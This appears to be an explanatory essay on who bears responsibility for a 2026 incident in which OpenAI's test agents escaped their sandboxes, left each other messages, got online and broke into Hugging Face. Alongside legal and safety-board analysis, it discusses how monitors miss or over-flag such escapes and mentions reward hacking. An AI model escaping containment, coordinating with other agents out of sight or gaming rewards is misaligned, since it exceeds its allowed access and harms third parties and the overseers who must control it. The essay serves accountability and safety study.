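Some of the warning signs could have been acted on, and others should have been. Even "could" is generous for the file of April 20. "Should" seems right for the alert of June 27, because the responders had already established what was going on. It probably also fits the sighting in late May, though it would help to know what the team understood. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on these missed signs, so the difference between "could" and "should" may matter in court.

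OpenAI left the question of how its staff had handled alignment incidents to a separate review, which it did not seem to have published by early December 2026. It has published related documents, including *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September, which came with six reports of concerning model behaviour. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from the same month, has guidelines on investigating such incidents, and *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, has a section on incident response. OpenAI presents none of these as the promised review.

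### Why counting missed signals misleads

The number of warnings a company missed is a poor basis for grading it. The Next Web picked out two, in late May and on June 27, and a hostile reader could easily find a dozen in OpenAI's timeline. But investigators make such a timeline by working backwards from the break-in, which leaves out similar-looking alerts that led nowhere. This would be a problem even for an investigator with no hindsight bias.

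In an invented example, a lab runs a million agent tasks, and 1 in 10,000 is a real escape. The lab's monitor catches 95% of escapes and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless runs, which sounds excellent. Of the 100 escapes, it flags 95. But it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless runs. The chance that a flagged run is a real escape is therefore

P(escape | flag) = 95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%,

or fewer than 1 flag in 100.

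Someone who ignored every flag would be correct on 99% of them but would miss every escape. After an escape does damage, an investigator may find its flag in the log with the note "probably nothing". That note looks awful on its own, but less so alongside ten thousand identical notes that were correct.

Catching more escapes would hardly help this lab, because even if the monitor caught all 100, still only 0.99% of its flags would be real. Reducing the share of harmless runs it wrongly flags from 1% to 0.01% would make almost half of its flags real. Real monitors have the same problem. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI auditors caught about 98% of reward hacking in agents' logs, but raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. Only 40% of the alarms were real, and the share would be lower wherever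 cheating was rarer.

To judge fairly whether staff were vigilant, an investigator needs to know how many similar alerts they received in the same weeks, how many they looked into, and what they found. OpenAI's report includes none of this information. If the company's security team had dealt with hundreds of harmless scanning alerts that June, the team's calm would be easier to understand.

But a flood of false alarms only excuses people for doubting a flag or not investigating it. On June 27, the responders did investigate, and they found that agents really were using the store to communicate and move around the network. After that, the other false alarms were no longer a good reason to carry on.

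### Would the current monitor have caught it?

OpenAI writes that if its current chain-of-thought monitoring had been running, it would have paged the security team "more than a day" before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents were often explicit about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident, and for its review of old runs it had used what it learned to help the monitor catch more of the kinds of behaviour involved. If the deployed monitor includes those improvements, its success on this incident would be little evidence of how well it would catch new kinds of misbehaviour.

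The claim that the monitor would have paged the team in time is hard to evaluate without a false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flagged every run would have done the same. Neither the technical report nor the blog post gives that rate. A more convincing test would use a monitor tuned only on material from before July, mix the incident's transcripts with a large random sample of ordinary ones, and report both the catches and the false alarms. It would also help to test hacking runs separately, because harmless hacking runs probably contain a lot of alarming text.

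OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system with several layers, starting with probes that read a model's internal activity, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally people. Layers are a sensible way to reduce false alarms. In the invented lab, a second check with the same error rates but independent mistakes would pass on about 90 real escapes and 100 false alarms. Nearly half of the cases that reached a person would then be real, but five more escapes would be missed. In practice the gain would be smaller, because layers built from similar models are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

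OpenAI also lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits of current internal traffic. The audits matter most here because most false alarms come from ordinary traffic. Missed cases are harder to count because nobody knows how many there are. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI acknowledged it could not yet confidently measure how much an earlier monitor for its internal coding agents missed on open-ended real traffic.

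People can receive a warning in time and still not act on it. People at OpenAI had an alert on June 27 and let the test continue. OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts is therefore at least as important as the monitor. Under this rule, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. If the June 27 alert had counted as severe, the rule would have stopped the run, because the alert was genuine. But the rule's effectiveness also depends on the false-alarm rate. A lab with 20,000 runs a day and a 1% false-alarm rate would page somebody about every seven minutes, and its staff would soon start clearing alerts without much thought.

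### Challenger and Columbia

People can also get used to warnings that are real. The best-known study of this concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A rubber seal called an O-ring had failed in one of its booster rockets. After about ten years of research, Vaughan (1996) argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* that the launch was a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct. She rejected the explanation the official inquiry and the press had mostly settled on, that managers under pressure knowingly overrode engineers' objections.

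The seals had given trouble on earlier flights. Each time, engineers worked out what had gone wrong and fixed it, for instance by adding heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept coming back, so NASA came to view the problem as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Nobody had to decide to be reckless, because each anomaly they accepted became part of what they considered normal, and they judged the next one against that. Before the last launch, engineers warned about the cold, but they didn't have enough data to persuade the managers.

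In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and another seven astronauts. A piece of foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing, and the shuttle broke up on its way home. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) uses Vaughan's term in the title of its section on the two disasters. The board found that foam may have come off on every mission, and that foam from one part of the tank, the left bipod ramp, had come off on 10% of the flights for which there was visual evidence.

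The shuttle's design requirements did not allow the tank to shed any debris, but debris damaged Columbia on its first flight, in 1981, and NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recounts that engineers said then they would have had difficulty clearing the shuttle to fly if they had known the debris was coming. By 2003, earlier debris strikes were taken as reassurance. Human Factors 101's *Space Shuttle Columbia* quotes a message sent to the crew after debris hit Columbia that year: "We have seen this same phenomenon on several other flights". The board found a "pattern of acceptance" throughout NASA that lacked sufficient engineering justification.

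According to AIChE's *Self evaluation tool*, a training document from a chemical engineers' society, the belief that foam was harmless came from the limited observation that it had not yet caused a disaster. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if a certain kind of strike destroys the shuttle one time in ten, there is still a 35% chance (0.9^10) of surviving ten such strikes.

The comparison with OpenAI is limited. NASA had years to get used to its anomalies, while OpenAI had about six weeks between the first sighting and the restart on July 7. There is no public evidence that the on-call staff had come to see message boards as normal. The repairs were more alike, since OpenAI closed the hole it knew about and went back to testing, much as NASA's engineers patched the seals and went back to flying. Unlike the seals, though, the agents looked for another way out.

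Vaughan also found that knowledge at NASA was scattered among groups that told each other too little. This may be the better comparison for OpenAI. By July 5, people at OpenAI knew that agents were leaving each other messages, getting online and moving around the company's network, but this was news to the leaders deciding what to do about the outage.

### When the failure is of a new kind

Staff can investigate an anomaly before they understand it, so it is fairer to judge OpenAI's on-call team on June 27 by whether they did that than by whether they foresaw where the anomaly would lead. bad.technology's *Columbia Breaks Apart on Re-entry* reports that during the shuttle's last flight, engineers asked for images of the damaged wing and managers refused. The engineers didn't need to know how the foam had affected the wing to ask for images that could help them find out whether there was a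 problem.

Research labs get too many strange results to stop and investigate each one. They should pursue those that contradict something the safety of the work depends on. NASA required that the tank shed no debris, so any foam strike meant that either the requirement or the tank was wrong. OpenAI relied on its agents being separate from each other and, in these tests, from the internet. A stray file in the store on April 20 did not clearly contradict this, but agents exchanging messages and getting online did.

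There is also some disagreement about how new the failure was. Horatau (2026), writing as a security engineer in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, sees a familiar failure to isolate the agents properly. Designers of modern sandboxes assume that something will eventually break out, and plan for it. Cooperation among the agents was new and hard to interpret, but Horatau is right about the part that matters for June 27 and July 5. Intruders taking over a shared service is an old problem, and security teams know to find out how far the intruders got before restarting.

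It is therefore fair to expect only that someone who saw the isolation fail would have made sure a named person was finding out why, and that this person could pause the work in the meantime. On June 27, that would have meant pausing one test for perhaps a day or two while somebody read the messages.

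## Who is responsible?

Calling someone "responsible" for a failure can mean at least four things: that they caused it, had a duty to prevent it, deserve blame for it, or owe compensation for it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew similar distinctions in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). Arguments about AI failures often go wrong because people switch from one meaning to another.

In the plainest sense, the agents caused the July break-in. So did everyone whose decisions contributed to it, including the people at OpenAI who restarted the tests and the people at JFrog who wrote the flawed software. But only OpenAI, and whoever it had put in charge of the tests, had a duty to keep the agents contained. Someone with that duty deserves blame only if they also knew or should have known about the danger and could have acted differently. An engineer who carefully followed a bad procedure,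 for example, may have had the duty but deserve no blame.

A company can owe compensation without being at fault. Under strict liability, a company that blasts rock near houses must pay for any windows it breaks, even if it took every precaution. A court could therefore make a company pay for an AI failure without deciding that anyone there behaved badly.

### How courts decide negligence

Most claims about accidental harm rest on negligence, which is roughly the law's word for carelessness that hurts somebody. The person suing has to prove four things:

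1. **Duty.** The defendant owed them reasonable care. In California almost everyone owes this to anyone they might foreseeably injure, but there are exceptions. In 2019 the state's supreme court refused to let businesses near a huge gas leak recover purely financial losses. Hugging Face's cleanup costs might count as purely financial, so it could lose a negligence claim even if OpenAI was careless.
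2. **Breach.** The defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. The American judge Learned Hand wrote this in 1947 as B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the chance of the harm and L its size. The students who judged the Duluth drawbridge were doing the same sum.
3. **Causation.** The harm would not have happened without the breach, and it was the sort of harm that the defendant should have been guarding against.
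4. **Harm.** The person suing suffered a loss that the law recognises.

Foreseeability matters for both breach and causation. Courts usually ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about.

The rule comes largely from a case about a fire in Sydney Harbour. In 1951 the ship Wagon Mound spilled furnace oil, which drifted to a wharf where men were welding. Molten metal set the oil alight and the wharf burned. The trial judge found that the company operating the ship had no reason to know this oil would burn on water, though it should have expected the oil to foul the wharf's slipways. Under an older rule, the company would have had to pay for the fire anyway because it resulted directly from the company's carelessness. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), the Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, rejected that rule. The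 company did not have to pay for the fire because it was a different kind of harm from the fouling the company should have expected.

*Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) had the opposite outcome. Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it, while they took a tea break. Two boys went in to explore, and a lamp fell down the hole. The paraffin turned to vapour and exploded, badly burning one of them, an eight-year-old. The House of Lords held that the Post Office was liable because anyone could have foreseen that a child might get burned playing with a paraffin lamp, even though nobody could have foreseen the explosion.

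A technically novel failure can be negligent for the same reason. In OpenAI's July case, the relevant kind of harm is that agents practising break-ins would break into somebody else's computer. OpenAI had built sandboxes to prevent more or less exactly that, so it would struggle to argue that nobody there had thought of it. To show negligence, nobody has to prove that OpenAI should also have foreseen the message board or the hundreds of cooperating agents.

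Lawyers can still argue about what counts as a kind under this rule. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover fell into a vat of molten chemicals at a factory. A splash was foreseeable, but nobody knew that the cover would react in the heat. A minute or two later, the vat erupted and burned a man standing nearby. The English Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different danger from a splash, and the employer did not have to pay. This is hard to reconcile with *Hughes*, since both victims were burned by something known to be hot. OpenAI could similarly argue that a cooperating collective is a different danger from one escaped agent. I doubt this would succeed, since Hugging Face's loss would be of the same kind either way.

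The answer also depends on who is suing. The owners of two ships damaged in the Sydney fire won their own case in 1966 with evidence that a competent ship's engineer would have known of a small risk of fire. The Privy Council held that a reasonable person doesn't ignore a small risk of serious harm when avoiding it costs nothing. In the earlier case, the wharf's owners had little reason to produce such evidence, because they had kept welding above the oil and a foreseeable fire would have been partly their own fault. So two courts reasonably reached opposite conclusions about whether the same fire was foreseeable.

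None of these decisions binds an American court, but most American courts ask a similar question. The harder part of a negligence claim against OpenAI may be showing which missing precaution would have stopped the break-in, since the July 5 response did not stop it. A claimant would do better to point to the decision to restart the tests without cutting them off from the internet.

### California's suit against OpenAI

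California's case, the most prominent so far, doesn't rest on negligence. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. Other states had acted earlier. In early August, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama announced a subpoena later that month.

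California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies, and misled the public about its sandboxes and monitoring. The complaint further alleges that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

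The lawsuit relies on two laws. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. These laws work better for a state than negligence does, because damages for negligence go to whoever suffered the loss, which here was mainly Hugging Face. The state also doesn't have to prove that any particular customer believed a misleading statement or lost money. Florida, however, included claims of negligence and strict liability when it sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT (PPC Land, 2026).

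The claim that OpenAI misled people may be the easiest to prove, because it requires comparing what the company promised with what it did, and OpenAI has already published much of what it did. This claim hardly depends on whether anyone could have predicted the attack. The nuisance claim probably depends more on what OpenAI knew. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint makers liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was hazardous. That ruling may be why Bonta stresses knowledge so heavily.

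At least one detail in the complaint looks doubtful. Bonta writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found out through an alert on its own systems and then contacted Hugging Face. This makes little difference to whether OpenAI should have noticed sooner, but a trial would have to resolve discrepancies like this.

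Bonta wants restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged practices, penalties of up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and court orders to end the practices and the nuisance. The total penalty depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once against both defendants, the maximum would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), a trivial sum for OpenAI. If each of a million misled users counted once against both, it would be $5 billion. The orders could matter more than the money, since a judge could in principle tell OpenAI how to isolate and monitor its tests.

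In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, says the suit seems to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has found. He also describes steps OpenAI has taken since July, including publishing detailed reports and strengthening its safeguards, which bear on what orders are still needed. The point about other labs is a weaker defence than it may look. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather reports. Most tugs didn't carry radios then, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. And if every lab had found the problem, OpenAI would have had more reason to expect it.

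*California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reports that Bonta repeated the main charges in a newsletter a week after filing. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026, so the allegations remain untested. A judge will probably decide most of the case without a jury, but that offers little protection against hindsight bias, which affects judges too.

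### What the Federal Trade Commission can compel

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is running a broader inquiry. On October 14 it sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, each more than 50 pages long. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. On October 26 the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had also received such demands. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively".

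These demands are civil investigative demands, though most news reports call them subpoenas. A subpoena can obtain existing documents and testimony, while a civil investigative demand can also require written answers to questions (FTC, 2025). That is useful in an incident investigation because a company may never have recorded why its staff let a test continue. A company can ask the FTC to narrow or cancel a demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

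The inquiry is still looking for breaches of a particular law. Under that law, an act is "deceptive" if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to them. It is "unfair" if it causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits elsewhere. If an agent broke out of a sandbox and harmed nobody, that would probably not be unfair to consumers, however alarming it was. But a company might have deceived them by advertising that its sandboxes were secure, which presumably explains the inquiry's interest in marketing.

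The FTC also keeps most investigations confidential until it files a complaint, so other labs may learn little from this one. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act separately allows it to require reports from companies for a general study and publish parts of what it learns. A 6(b) study of sandbox escapes would help engineers more, though it would do less to punish anyone.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

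On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel and was supposed to take over if the software made a mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents to prevent more of them, published its report on the crash in November 2019. Meanwhile, Arizona prosecutors were deciding whom to charge.

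| | What the NTSB found | What prosecutors did |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Vasquez spent about a third of the trip looking down and looked up about a second before the impact. Her failure to watch the road was the probable cause. | They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. |
| The software | It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. | They charged no engineer. |
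| The company | Uber assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators badly and did too little about their tendency to lose attention. | They announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. |

The software classified Herzberg as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and changed the classification several times. Each time, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was walking into the car's path. When it identified an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it held back hard braking for a second. Uber had added this delay to stop the car from braking at false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that system on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them.

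A few months earlier, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointing at them, but managers rarely checked the recordings. People are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and by removing the second operator Uber had made it more likely that nobody would be watching.

Both inquiries could be right. The NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash, so prosecutors did not charge someone blameless. But a criminal court has to find that a particular defendant committed a particular crime, and many people at Uber had each contributed a little. The NTSB could name all the contributing factors, partly because courts can't use its reports in suits for damages. It also recommended that authorities require safety plans before companies test such cars on public roads, which convicting Vasquez could not have achieved.

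*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, describes how people blame a human operator who had only limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology or its maker by putting the blame on the human. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island accident and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, whose pilots had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected.

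Tempe fits the idea imperfectly, since Vasquez had enough control to stop the car if she had been watching. The uneven consequences do fit it. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, on terms it didn't disclose, while the criminal case against Vasquez lasted nearly three years.

The OpenAI staff on call on June 27 could easily end up in the same position. They were closest to the failure, and their advice that the run need not stop looks terrible now. But they were not the ones who decided to leave the monitors off or to connect the software store to the internet. Firing them would look like accountability but leave both decisions in place.

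### Did the agents "go rogue"?

The opposite objection is that talk of a model "going rogue" moves blame from the company to the machine. Bonta writes in the complaint that such talk has "evoked science fiction fantasies". *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that Bonta told a press conference he rejects "the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines".

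He is right that the phrase can mislead. It suggests that a reliable system suddenly misbehaved, whereas OpenAI knew that its models cheated and had trained the research model to persist. But the phrase also conveys the important fact that no human told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Bonta's own wording, "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", could make a reader think that somebody at the company ordered it. An investigator who avoided describing what the agents did on their own, for fear of excusing OpenAI, would struggle to explain the incident.

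Most of the disagreement goes away once we distinguish causing a failure from having a duty to prevent it. If a dog that has bitten people before gets out through a broken gate and bites someone, the owner is still responsible even though the dog acted on its own, because the owner knew it might bite. California law similarly prevents a company that developed or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, the company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it.

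### For and against blame

The best argument for blame is that the people who take the risk are often not the ones who suffer from it. Any benefit from the July test went to OpenAI, while Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part, had to clean up. Making OpenAI pay would give it a reason to be careful even if regulators don't know which precautions work. This matters most for novel failures, because a checklist covers only the dangers someone has already thought of, while a company that expects to pay for any escape has a reason to look for others.

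It is less clear how well this works in practice. Medicine probably has the most evidence. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello et al., 2020) reviewed 37 studies and concluded that greater liability was not associated with better care. But insurance pays most malpractice claims, which weakens doctors' incentive to improve. A large AI company facing billions in penalties might respond more strongly, or it might spend the money on its legal defense.

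Victims also need redress, whether or not it deters anyone. A list of safety recommendations would have been little redress for Herzberg's family, who had lost her. Accountability also matters for public trust. People who never chose to live alongside these tests may reasonably want to see someone held responsible for them, and if no one is, they have less reason to believe the next assurance.

Publicity alone doesn't reliably lead to accountability. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines how developers, users of the technology, victims and lawmakers responded to AI failures. It covers 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mainly from the news. Having an identifiable responsible party did not necessarily lead to more accountability. Whether anyone responded, and how, depended heavily on who had built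 the system, who was hurt and how badly. Because the database relies on the press, it will miss quiet settlements and harms that no journalist noticed, but the finding still weakens the case for relying on bad press instead of courts.

The most serious worry about blame is that it encourages concealment. Investigators depend on what companies record and agree to hand over, and people who expect punishment have reasons to record less. OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times is now an allegation against it, and lawyers at other labs have probably noticed. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. If that is accurate, OpenAI responded roughly as one would expect from a company that the investigator was about to sue.

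Yet the figure of 80 came out because an investigator with legal powers asked for it, while OpenAI had volunteered 27. The two counts may use different definitions, so the gap could be smaller than it looks. Still, the threat of blame seems here to have brought out information that OpenAI had not volunteered.

Scapegoating is unfair to the scapegoat, and it also makes the problem look solved. If Uber had replaced Vasquez and changed nothing else, the next operator would have sat alone in the same car, watching the same software. This is a good reason to blame organisations before individuals. OpenAI can pay Hugging Face, and can obey a court order to isolate its tests, without anyone first deciding which employee to punish. Blaming the company first would also give the on-call team less to lose by explaining why they let the run continue, although OpenAI's lawyers might still prefer them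 to stay silent.

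## How safety boards draw lessons from accidents

Witnesses to aviation accidents have long been reluctant to talk, and aviation responded mainly by separating the search for causes from the search for culprits. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, requires in Annex 13 to the treaty on international flying that the sole objective of an accident investigation be to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Countries write this rule into their own laws. The British provision, *Purpose of the investigation of accidents and incidents*, follows the annex almost word for word.

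The rule covers only the safety investigation. Police, regulators and victims' lawyers can still run their own inquiries, as long as they keep them separate. Safety investigators can still write that a pilot forgot to set the flaps, because nobody can prevent another such crash without knowing that. But they then have to find out why it was easy to forget and why nothing warned the crew.

### From the first call to the last reply

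The NTSB, the American board that investigated the Uber crash in Tempe, has five members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Airways explains that Congress separated the board from the Department of Transportation in 1974 because the regulators might be part of the problem.

The NTSB describes its procedure in *The Investigative Process*. After someone notifies the board of an accident, its managers decide whether to send a team. The board must investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States but can choose among road crashes. If the event turns out to be a crime, the police or the FBI take the lead. Otherwise, investigators secure the wreckage and recorders, collect maintenance records and interview people. They can enter the site, inspect company records and subpoena anyone who refuses to cooperate.

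Safety boards also need people who understand the machine, and most of those people work for its manufacturer. Under the party system, the NTSB invites manufacturers, operators and others with relevant expertise to join the investigation as parties. The parties' staff work under the NTSB's direction, and lawyers may not take part. *The Party System*, the board's guide, explains that the parties check the factual reports before the NTSB publishes them, but take no part in the analysis. They can submit their own proposed findings, which are also made public. The board members vote on the probable cause at a public meeting, usually one to two years after the accident.

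Each recommendation has a number, a named recipient and a specific request. The NTSB asks for a reply within 90 days. Federal law requires the Secretary of Transportation to reply, but companies don't have to. The NTSB then grades the response with labels such as "Open—Acceptable Response" or "Closed—Unacceptable Action". The recipient can ask for a particular grade, but the board decides. The board also keeps the correspondence public, and when the NTSB (2026) wrote to Ford about two fatal crashes, it warned that it would treat a reply marked confidential as no reply.

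### How far the legal protections go

The U.S. Code bars board reports from civil suits for damages, so a company can accept the board's conclusion about its product without worrying that a jury will treat it as a finding of liability.

The legal protection for a safety board's investigation covers its conclusions much more than its facts. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Testimony of Board Employees* (2014) confirms that courts may admit the factual reports. Investigators can also testify about what they found, but they can't give opinions, and in damages suits they must testify outside the courtroom. An engineer who tells investigators about skipping an inspection might therefore hurt the company's case.

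The ban in the American statute also applies only to suits for damages, so it doesn't prevent prosecutors from building a case on investigators' conclusions. In an article for BCS, the British computing society, Whitby considers it vital to prevent that.

Cockpit recordings have stronger protection. In 1988, a Delta crew joked about flight attendants' dating habits "in case we crash", moments before their plane crashed. The release of the tape embarrassed the pilots and the airline and led Congress to ban such releases, according to WNYC's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private*. The NTSB must still publish the relevant parts of the transcript. A court can let a party to a lawsuit have the recording if a fair trial requires it, but must keep it from the public.

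Technology has weakened this protection too. In May 2026, people used AI tools to reconstruct cockpit audio from images of sound frequencies that the NTSB had published after a UPS crash. One of them, who said he knew nothing about audio, needed about ten minutes. The NTSB temporarily took the public files for all its investigations offline.

### The crash in Mountain View

On March 23, 2018, Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, was driving to work through Mountain View, California, in a Tesla Model X with Autopilot on. Autopilot steered and controlled the speed, but Huang was supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary. Engineers call this Level 2, or partial, automation.

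The car's log let investigators reconstruct the last ten seconds, which the safety magazine ISHN described:

- **10 to 6 seconds before impact:** The Tesla followed another car at about 65 mph.
- **5.9 seconds:** Autopilot steered left, towards the paved wedge between the highway and an exit ramp. At the end of the wedge, 560 feet away, was a crash attenuator, a device that cushions collisions with a concrete barrier.
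- **3.9 seconds:** The system no longer detected a car ahead and began accelerating towards its set speed of 75 mph.
- **Impact:** The Tesla hit the attenuator at about 71 mph. It had given no collision warning and had not braked automatically. Huang had neither braked nor steered away, and he died in hospital.

This sequence explains one crash, but to learn something more general, investigators had to find the conditions that allowed each step. Huang had a game open on his phone. Tesla judged drivers' attention largely by the force of their hands on the steering wheel, which is a poor measure of where they are looking. An earlier crash had wrecked the attenuator, but the highway patrol had not reported the damage and the state was slow to make such repairs. Autopilot had also steered towards the same place days earlier, and Huang had corrected it, as The Nation (Thailand)'s *Deadly Tesla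 crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* recounts.

The investigators then looked for the same weakness elsewhere. The NTSB had already investigated a fatal Autopilot crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, in which Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds. Six carmakers relied only on steering force to check drivers' attention, so the weakness was not unique to Tesla. Distraction by phones was an even wider problem.

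In *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, the NTSB gives a probable cause in two parts. Autopilot steered the car out of its lane because of the system's limitations, and Huang did not respond because he was distracted, probably by the game, and relied too much on Autopilot. Tesla's weak driver monitoring contributed to the crash, and the broken attenuator made Huang's injuries worse.

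The last step was to find someone able to change each condition. In February 2020, the NTSB made nine new recommendations and repeated seven old ones. It asked nine phone makers to develop a way to lock distracting functions while a car is moving. It asked Apple, Huang's employer, to ban staff from using phones while driving for work, except in emergencies. It had written to California's transportation agency in 2019, before finishing the investigation. The recommendations about cars went mainly to Tesla and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety.

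### What happened to the recommendations

| What the NTSB asked for | Who could do it | What had happened by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether Autopilot poses an unreasonable risk | NHTSA | It declined in 2020, but opened an investigation in 2021. A recall followed in 2023. |
| Set standards for monitoring drivers, then require them | NHTSA and SAE International, an engineering standards body | NHTSA did research but set no standard. The NTSB recorded no response from SAE. |
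| Record what the automation was doing before a crash (first requested in 2017) | The Department of Transportation and NHTSA | NHTSA made carmakers report crashes from 2021, but did not make them record these data. |
| Limit Autopilot to suitable conditions and monitor drivers better (first requested in 2017) | Tesla | The NTSB graded Tesla's response unacceptable in 2020. |

NHTSA (2020) replied four months after the board's meeting that it had not found an Autopilot investigation warranted. It also rejected the idea of checking that carmakers limit Level 2 systems to suitable conditions, arguing that the systems varied too much and could change after sale through software updates.

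NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled just over two million vehicles because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that 98.8% of them had received the software update intended as the remedy. This doesn't show that the update works, a question NHTSA had begun investigating in 2024. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported that in March 2026 NHTSA also moved its separate investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system to a stage that typically precedes a recall.

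It is hard to say how much the NTSB contributed to any of this. It had asked for the investigation 18 months before NHTSA opened it, but the emergency-vehicle crashes alone might have prompted it.

Ford's BlueCruise system is a better sign that the lessons spread. Ford made no Level 2 cars when the NTSB issued its early recommendations, so it never received them. But BlueCruise later included two of the safeguards the NTSB had wanted from other companies. A camera watched the driver's eyes, and the hands-free mode worked only on approved roads.

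These safeguards did not prevent two crashes in 2024 that killed three people. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the NTSB found that one of the drivers had looked at the road for only one of the last five seconds before the crash, in three short glances. Each glance reset the timer for Ford's warning. The board has asked Ford to count repeated short distractions, and asked NHTSA to require this of every carmaker. Ford promised "serious consideration", according to Shepardson.

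### The choice of a probable cause

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. The investigator maps who was supposed to keep whom within safe limits, from the machine's operator up to the regulator, and asks what people at each level knew, what they believed about the level below, and why their actions made sense to them. Leveson prefers this to treating an accident as a chain of failures with a cause at one end. She argues that investigators choose where the chain starts and which links matter, and too often stop at the person nearest the accident. Accidents can also happen when every part works as designed.

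In Mountain View, Huang was supposed to supervise Autopilot, Tesla was supposed to make sure he did, and NHTSA was supposed to make sure Tesla's cars were safe. In its 2020 reply, NHTSA repeated several times that Level 2 systems require an attentive driver. But the crash had shown that a driver could stop paying attention without the car doing much about it. Leveson's method would make NHTSA's belief a central finding, whereas the NTSB's statement of probable cause doesn't mention NHTSA.

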